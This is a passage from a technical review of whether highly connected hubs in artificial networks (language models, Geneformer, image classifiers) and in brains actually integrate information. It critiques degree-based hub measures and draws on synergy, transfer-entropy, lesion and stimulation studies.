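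*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reviews findings that randomly initialised networks lack the synergistic core, and that removing synergistic heads harms complex tasks much more than removing redundant ones. Training synergistic regions with reinforcement learning also produced larger gains than training redundant ones, but supervised training showed no such advantage.

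These results are more relevant to integration than a link count is, but the ranking is relative, so some heads will always rank as most synergistic even if every head is mostly redundant. Removing redundant heads should also do little damage because other heads can replace them. A stronger comparison would use heads from the same layers that are neither especially redundant nor especially synergistic.

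*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) found redundancy in early layers. In all three models it tested, every group of three heads shared less information jointly than the sum over its pairs. For example, with three copies of one coin flip, each pair shares one bit, for a sum of three, but the joint measure gives only two. This result doesn't rule out synergy in the middle layers. It also concerns information that heads share with one another, which differs from information they give about an answer.

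### Hubs counted by causal links

Researchers can also define hubs by interventions instead of correlations. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* did this for the single-cell model Geneformer by zeroing each of 4,065 sparse-autoencoder features in layer 5 and recording changes in the features of layers 6, 11 and 17. It counted a link if the standardised change exceeded 0.5 and was consistent enough across 20 cells. This produced 1,393,850 links, or 343 per feature on average.

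All these links run outwards, so they measure how widely a feature's influence spreads but not how many earlier features affect it. Supporting the study's suggestion that hubs are bottlenecks would also require removing features in layers 0 to 4 and counting how many of them change each hub. A high count would show that many earlier features affect the hub, but a factorial test would still be needed to show whether they interact.

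Over the observed range, the upper tail of the link distribution is lighter than exponential, although the study calls the distribution heavy-tailed. A heavy tail eventually falls off more slowly than an exponential distribution. If the distribution were exponential with a mean of 343, the largest of 4,065 counts would typically be about 3,000, and 5.4 per cent of features would have more than 1,000 links. The study found only 1.8 per cent.

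A lognormal distribution with the study's mean of 343 and median of 284 fits better. It would put 2.0 per cent of features above 1,000 links and 18 per cent above 500, compared with the observed 1.8 and 18.7 per cent. Lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, but this one's tail would exceed the exponential's only beyond about 4,000 links, nearly twice the observed maximum of 2,138. The counts are clearly skewed, but these figures do not establish a heavy tail, let alone a power law.

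The number of links a feature has also depends on the analysis settings. An earlier analysis traced 30 features with known biological associations, using 200 cells and all 12 later layers. Those features averaged 1,737 links, more than 98 per cent of features had in the exhaustive analysis.

Most of the gap comes from the number of layers. The average feature in the exhaustive analysis had 171 links to layer 6, 109 to layer 11 and 63 to layer 17. Linear interpolation between these layers gives about 1,330 links over all 12 layers. The remaining difference could come from using more cells, which makes small effects easier to detect, or from the choice of features.

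The study also removed features three at a time, in eight groups, and recorded 5,000 effects on later features. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1 per cent of cases and larger in only 0.14 per cent. The study concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates requiring several of them at once.

This conclusion does not follow. If a later feature needed all three features, removing any one would abolish its response, so the joint effect would be a third of the sum of the individual effects. The average ratio for features from the same biological pathway was 0.59, which could occur if later features partly depended on all three in this way. It could also occur if the three formed a chain. Each group took one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the later ones may have passed on a signal from the earlier ones. The results do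 count against the features being purely backups for one another, which would make the joint effect larger than the sum.

A useful test would be to remove all three features and then restore them one at a time. If any one of them brought the response back, they would be substitutes. If none did so alone but all three did together, the response would require a combination of them.

### Channels shared among vision circuits

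Circuit studies of image classifiers can also identify hubs by counting the circuits that contain each channel. Rajaram and colleagues connect channels in successive layers by multiplying the size of a channel's activation by the gradient of the next channel's response. They call this functional connectivity, but the gradient makes it closer to effective connectivity. On images of cars, the method recovered the windows-and-wheels circuit in InceptionV1.

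In a classifier trained on images that each pair two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, the circuits for "tabby and pyjamas" and "tabby and joystick" shared channels that detect the cat. Such a channel belongs to many circuits because the network reuses one feature, so it distributes information to several outputs without necessarily combining it with other information.

The classifier as a whole used both objects. When Rajaram and colleagues disabled the sports-car circuit and showed a sports car with a loafer, the network spread its prediction about evenly over all the classes containing a loafer. Researchers could use these paired images in a factorial test, for example by showing a cat, pyjamas, both or neither, and look for channels that respond specifically to the pair.

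In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi build several circuits for each image. They zero one channel at a time and measure how much the activation of each channel in the next layer drops. They keep a link if the drop is unusually large and if many of the images that most activate the first channel also strongly activate the second. Zeroing these circuits in four convolutional networks lowered the average logit from 18.2 to 9.6, while zeroing the same number of random channels lowered it to 15.9.

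Zeroing channels one at a time cannot distinguish an AND gate from an ADDER, and it can miss the inputs of an OR gate. Testing every combination would avoid both problems, but the number of combinations doubles with each added channel.

The image-overlap rule may also exclude channels that combine information. Suppose that, of the ten images that activate a wheel detector most strongly, three show cars and the rest show bicycles and carts. If a car detector's top ten images all show cars, the two channels can share at most three images, for a score of at most 0.3. A channel that copied the wheel detector would score 1. The rule therefore favours links that pass a concept on over links that combine it with another.

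Kwon and colleagues found a wheel circuit that tanks, minibuses and moving vans share. As with the cat detector, its channels could belong to many circuits because the network reuses the same feature. The architecture can also make a channel recur within a circuit. Each block in ResNet50 adds its output to its input, so a channel can keep the same content and number from block to block. In one example, channel 861 appears in four successive blocks.

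A shared channel may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated features. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts, so it could belong to circuits for both animals and vehicles. In a graph of channels, it might look like a connector hub even if the network never uses the two features together. For this reason, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) connects clusters of whole activation patterns instead of single channels.

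A factorial test can help identify such a unit, but a ReLU can produce an interaction by itself. Suppose a cat face and a car front each add 6 to the unit's input, and the unit subtracts 2 before applying the ReLU. Its activation is 0 with neither feature, 4 with one and 10 with both. The interaction is 2, because 10 is 2 more than the sum of the separate activations, even though the features are unrelated. An experimenter could test whether the network uses this extra activation by showing both features, lowering the unit from 10 to 8, and checking whether the prediction changes.

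## Evidence from brains: recordings, lesions and stimulation

Long before anyone drew a co-activation graph of a language model, neuroscientists asked whether well-connected parts of a network integrate information. They have mapped hubs in the brain's wiring and activity, compared patients with damage to different kinds of hub, and stimulated hubs directly. The patient studies are small, but they suggest that regions with links to several communities matter more for integration than regions that just have many links.

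### The rich club in brain wiring

Much of this work concerns the rich club, a set of hubs with more links to one another than their degrees alone would predict. Van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011) described one in the human brain, using a form of MRI that traces bundles of nerve fibres. According to the review *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure*, it contains 12 of 82 regions, among them the precuneus, the hippocampus and the thalamus, and every region has at least one link to it. In simulations, weakening the links inside the club reduced the network's efficiency more than weakening other links. Efficiency is calculated from the lengths of shortest paths in the wiring diagram, so this result doesn't show which signals take those paths or whether the club's regions combine those signals.

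The evidence from macaques depends on how researchers treat connection strength. Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2012), in *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex and Its Role in Network*, reported a rich club from many collated tracer studies, in which a dye injected into one region reveals which others connect to it. *Connection strength of the macaque connectome augments topological and functional network attributes* used incoming connections from 91 regions. When it ignored strengths, the club exceeded chance only for in-degrees (numbers of incoming links) between 36 and 56, although the six regions it selected as hubs each had an in-degree of at least 71. When it included strengths, the club was significant over a wider range that reached 75.

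Density probably explains much of this. A region that receives links from 71 of the 90 others has 79 per cent of the incoming links it could have. If those links were spread evenly, about 79 per cent of the possible links between hubs would exist by chance. Even if all of them existed, the density among hubs would be only 1/0.79 = 1.27 times as high. The same limit applies to co-activation graphs if researchers keep most of the links.

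*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* puts 40,218 neurons in the fruit fly's rich club, about 30 per cent of the brain, compared with 11 neurons, or 4 per cent, in the worm *C. elegans*. The study used a cutoff that it describes as arbitrary, and it found no rich club when it counted only outgoing links. Two neurons in the fly's club are 5.4 times as likely to be connected as two neurons in the brain as a whole. But if members had 2.3 times the average number of links, random wiring alone would make them about 5.3 times (2.3²) as likely to connect, so the study's comparison with randomly connected networks is more useful.

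### Information flow between single neurons

Fibre maps show where signals could travel. To estimate where they do travel, researchers can record many neurons at once and compute transfer entropy, which measures how much neuron A's present activity improves a prediction of neuron B's next activity:

TE(A→B) = I(B_next; A_now | B_past)

The measure conditions on B's past to remove whatever that past already predicts. Unlike a correlation, it has a direction, but a third neuron that drives A slightly earlier than B can still produce a false link from A to B.

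In cultured slices of mouse cortex, Nigam, Shimono and colleagues found that 20 per cent of the neurons accounted for 70 per cent of the information transfer into and out of the network (*Rich club neurons dominate Information Transfer in local cortical networks*). An earlier analysis of 15 cultures by Nigam, Sporns and colleagues had put the share at 80 per cent (*Patterns of information flow in local cortical networks*, 2014). The neurons that carried most of the transfer were also more densely and strongly connected to one another than chance would predict.

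*Like air traffic, information flows through neuron 'hubs' in the brain* (2016), a university press release on Medical Xpress, describes the published result as 70 per cent of all information passing through a fifth of the neurons. The measurement adds up links between pairs of neurons, although "passing through" suggests messages travelling along a route. A neuron that sends a lot and receives little would therefore count as a hub even if nothing passed through it.

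Faber, Timme and colleagues (2019), in *Computation is concentrated in rich clubs of local cortical networks*, tested for integration. They recorded between 98 and 594 neurons in each of 25 cultures and built a network for each culture at each of three timescales, 75 in all. The information each neuron received followed a roughly lognormal distribution (its logarithm followed a bell curve). The top 8.5 per cent of neurons received as much information as all the others together. A lognormal distribution with that property has a standard deviation of 1.37 on the natural-log scale, and its top 20 per cent hold 70 per cent of the total, the same share that Nigam and colleagues found. The hubs therefore look like the upper end of one continuous distribution, not a separate class of neuron.

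For every neuron R with significant links from two others, A and B, Faber and colleagues divided the information that the pair gives about R's next state into four parts:

I(R; A, B) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

The synergistic part served as the measure of computation. It averaged 0.027 bits per bit of the receiver's entropy when the receiver belonged to the rich club and 0.01 when it did not. Rich-club neurons accounted for about 88 per cent of a network's synergy. This share is inflated because they take part in more triplets, but it was still larger than their share of triplets.

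Strong links can produce some synergy by themselves, so the researchers shuffled the spike times to disrupt the joint firing of the two senders while preserving transfer entropy. The shuffled data often still had more synergy inside the club than outside it, but the real values were higher, significantly so in 66 of the 75 networks.

This is the best evidence from recordings that hubs integrate, and studies of co-activation hubs in language models have no close counterpart to it. Faber and colleagues also cite earlier work by Timme and colleagues, which found that the amount of computation in a neuron varied with how many outputs the neurons feeding it had, but not systematically with how many inputs it received. A count of incoming links would therefore have been a poor guide to integration, even in tissue where integration is associated with rich-club membership.

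Synergy can also be positive when two inputs add, as with the related measure in the previous section, and the recordings missed many neurons in the cultures. Differences in firing rate could also create a false rich club. *Uniting functional network topology and oscillations in the fronto-parietal single unit network*, a study of single neurons in behaving primates, checked for this with a model in which all rates were equal. It found no sign that firing rates or its method of estimating links had this effect. Hubs in the recorded networks had up to 15 per cent more links among themselves than hubs in randomised networks.

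### Degree and the size of communities

Studies of whole human brains usually correlate the activity of regions while a person rests in a scanner. Several of these studies described parts of the default mode system, a set of regions that are active together at rest, as the brain's hubs. Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013) objected in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks* that ranking regions by degree may pick out parts of large systems instead of critical points in the network.

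A numerical example reproduces the objection. Suppose a graph has one community of 100 units and four communities of 20. Each community follows its own independent signal, and any two members of the same community correlate at 0.64. One more unit, the bridge, is half the sum of the four small communities' signals, so it correlates at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with each of their 80 members. At a cutoff of 0.3, the bridge has 80 links and each member of the large community has 99. A list of the top 50 units by degree would therefore come entirely from the large community and omit the bridge, the only unit that combines several signals. Ranking units by the sum of their correlations puts the bridge even further behind, with a score of 32 against 63 for each member of the large community.

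Power and colleagues proposed two other ways to find hubs. The first is to use the participation coefficient to find regions that take part in several communities. In the example, the bridge scores 0.75 and the members of the large community score 0. The second is to find places where several brain systems lie within a small volume. The two methods identified a common set of distributed regions, which differed from those in earlier reports.

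A unit can have links to many communities without integrating their signals. A recording site on the border between two regions picks up a mixture of their signals and so correlates with both, even if no cell there receives input from either. The bridge in the example combines its four signals only because the example defines it that way.

How finely researchers divide the brain also affects how many links each node has. Liu and Tian (2014) address this in *A Data-Driven Method to Reduce the Impact of Region Size on Degree* for graphs whose nodes are voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan. A large region contains many voxels with similar activity, so each gains links to all the others in the region. Sparse autoencoders could have the same problem. If a larger dictionary split one feature into thirty similar ones that often fired together, each could gain 29 links without any change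 in the language model.

Power and colleagues' objection also applies to the hubs in language models, because Zheng and colleagues and He and colleagues both select them by degree. Zheng and colleagues named their recurring hubs after the default network, which is part of the system whose hub status is in dispute. A degree ranking can't show whether the 40 or so recurring hubs in Qwen2.5 connect several communities or all sit inside the biggest one. Computing their participation coefficients would show which is the case, without new recordings.

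### Damage to high-degree and connector regions

If degree and participation identify different regions, damage to those regions should have different effects. Gratton, Nomura and colleagues tested this in *Focal Brain Lesions to Critical Locations Cause Widespread Disruption of the Modular*, which studied 35 patients, 25 with strokes and the rest with head injuries or tumours. They built a co-activation graph of about 90 regions from the scans of 24 healthy people and calculated each region's participation coefficient and within-community degree. For each patient, they averaged each measure across the damaged regions, weighted by how much of each region was damaged. They then measured the modularity of the patient's own graph, meaning how cleanly it divided into communities.

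Patients whose damage fell more on connectors had lower modularity (r = −0.41). Damage to regions with many links inside their own community had no such relationship (r = 0.14), and the two correlations differed significantly. The researchers call these regions "hubs", but they measure within-community degree, not total degree. Their connectors need not have many links.

Losing a connector removes links between communities, which by itself should raise modularity. Healthy participants with fewer connectors did have higher modularity. In patients, however, modularity fell, so the links among the surviving regions must have changed. The correlation also appeared in the undamaged half of the brain (r = −0.44).

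These correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.41 accounts for 17 per cent of the variation among patients. Across the five graph densities Gratton and colleagues tried, the whole-brain correlation ranged from −0.28 to −0.41, and with 35 patients a correlation must reach about −0.33 to be significant at the usual level. In the undamaged hemisphere, the range was −0.09 to −0.44. The correlation was always negative, which is reassuring, but the most prominently quoted values are the largest. Lesion size was nearly unrelated to modularity (r = −0.10), so the result does not seem to reflect the amount of damage alone.

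A patient might not notice a change in modularity, which is a property of a graph. Warren and colleagues (2014) looked at cognition and behaviour in 30 patients. Nineteen had damage to one of six locations chosen because they had high participation and lay near several systems, and eleven had damage to one of two locations with high degree. The first group had severe deficits across many abilities, while the second group's deficits were narrower. In a follow-up, *Brain Network Theory Can Predict Whether Neuropsychological Outcomes Will Differ from Clinical*, neuropsychologists predicted the patients' difficulties from the location of the damage and then rated how well their predictions matched the outcomes. This is a demanding comparison because clinicians already know a lot about what damage in each place usually does.

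However, with only two high-degree locations, something peculiar to either could account for the difference between the groups. Stroke damage also does not follow the boundaries of regions, and it often cuts fibres that only pass through the damaged area.

Findings about hubs depend heavily on how a hub is defined. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Brain hubs in lesion models*, studied 96 patients and defined "lesion hubs" as the regions whose damage best predicted changes in the network. They found two types, which shifted the network in different directions, one towards more integration. Because these regions were selected for their effect on the network, the result isn't evidence that highly connected regions matter. The review *Hub overload and failure as a final common pathway in neurological brain* reports that strokes involving hubs are associated with worse movement, poorer recovery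 and a higher risk of dementia. Larger strokes are more likely to hit a hub, so such comparisons need to account for stroke size.

Widespread deficits after damage to a region show that many abilities depend on it, but not that it combines information. For example, a region that only sent the same alerting signal to every community would have links to all of them, and losing it would impair nearly every ability.

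### Stimulation

Stimulation avoids some of the problems with lesions, because the experimenter chooses the target and the tissue survives. Bonifazi and colleagues (2009) stimulated single hub neurons in the developing hippocampus and changed the synchrony of the surrounding network. This showed that a single cell can influence the network, which correlation alone could not establish. The simulation of spiking nerve cells described in the first section offers one account of how such a hub could arise.

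Researchers can briefly disturb a region of the human brain with magnetic pulses through the skull. Gordon (2018) cites one such study, along with the lesion studies by Gratton and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues, as evidence that connector hubs are critical for interaction between networks.

In lesion and stimulation experiments, researchers act on the hub and observe what follows, so they measure its outgoing influence. A factorial test of the hub's inputs is difficult in living tissue because experimenters rarely know all of them.

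### Applying the designs to artificial networks

In an artificial network, the experimenter can record every unit, remove chosen units and restore them afterwards, whereas Gratton and colleagues could study only the damage their patients already had. With a language model, one could remove fifty units with high participation, then fifty with high within-community degree, with the two groups matched for layer, mean and variance, and compare the model's loss on the same texts. The model's weights also stay fixed during the test, while a patient's brain may have been reorganising for months before the scan.

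If the same design is applied to a transformer, any reorganisation like the one in the patients' undamaged hemispheres could appear only in layers after the one where a coordinate is zeroed. Brain regions influence one another in loops, so damage to one can alter the correlations among the rest. But in a transformer, zeroing a coordinate after layer 12 leaves every other coordinate at that point unchanged, so a graph of that layer would lose one node and otherwise stay the same.

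Transfer entropy similarly has to be adapted, because it gets its direction from time, and the closest equivalent in a single pass through a network is the order of layers. But each transformer layer adds its output to the existing residual stream, so coordinate 200 after layer 12 strongly resembles coordinate 200 after layer 11. Much of the apparent transfer between layers could therefore be coordinates keeping their earlier values. Residual-stream coordinates also differ from brain cells, which are physically distinct, because the choice of coordinates is partly a convention, as the rotation example showed.

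Long nerve fibres take a lot of resources to grow and run, so a brain that maintains them presumably benefits from them. Of the arguments from brains, this one carries over least to artificial networks. *Common Connectome Constraints* reports that rearranging the positions of the nodes could shorten the total wiring by half in *C. elegans* and by 30 per cent in the macaque, and suggests that brains keep the extra length because shortcuts make processing faster and more reliable. Hubs account for a large part of the resources used. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* describes the rich club's long-distance links as resource-intensive and finds that connections weaken with length, with a correlation of −0.6 in its human data.

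A nerve fibre takes energy and material to build and maintain, so its presence is indirect evidence that it is useful. Co-activation links in a language model don't provide this evidence, because nobody builds them and training doesn't penalise a unit for having many. The model's weights also have no length, unlike nerve fibres. In a standard transformer, weight matrices connect every residual-stream coordinate to every neuron of the next MLP, so all coordinates have the same degree by a simple count of connections. A high degree in the co-activation graph therefore reflects only activity.
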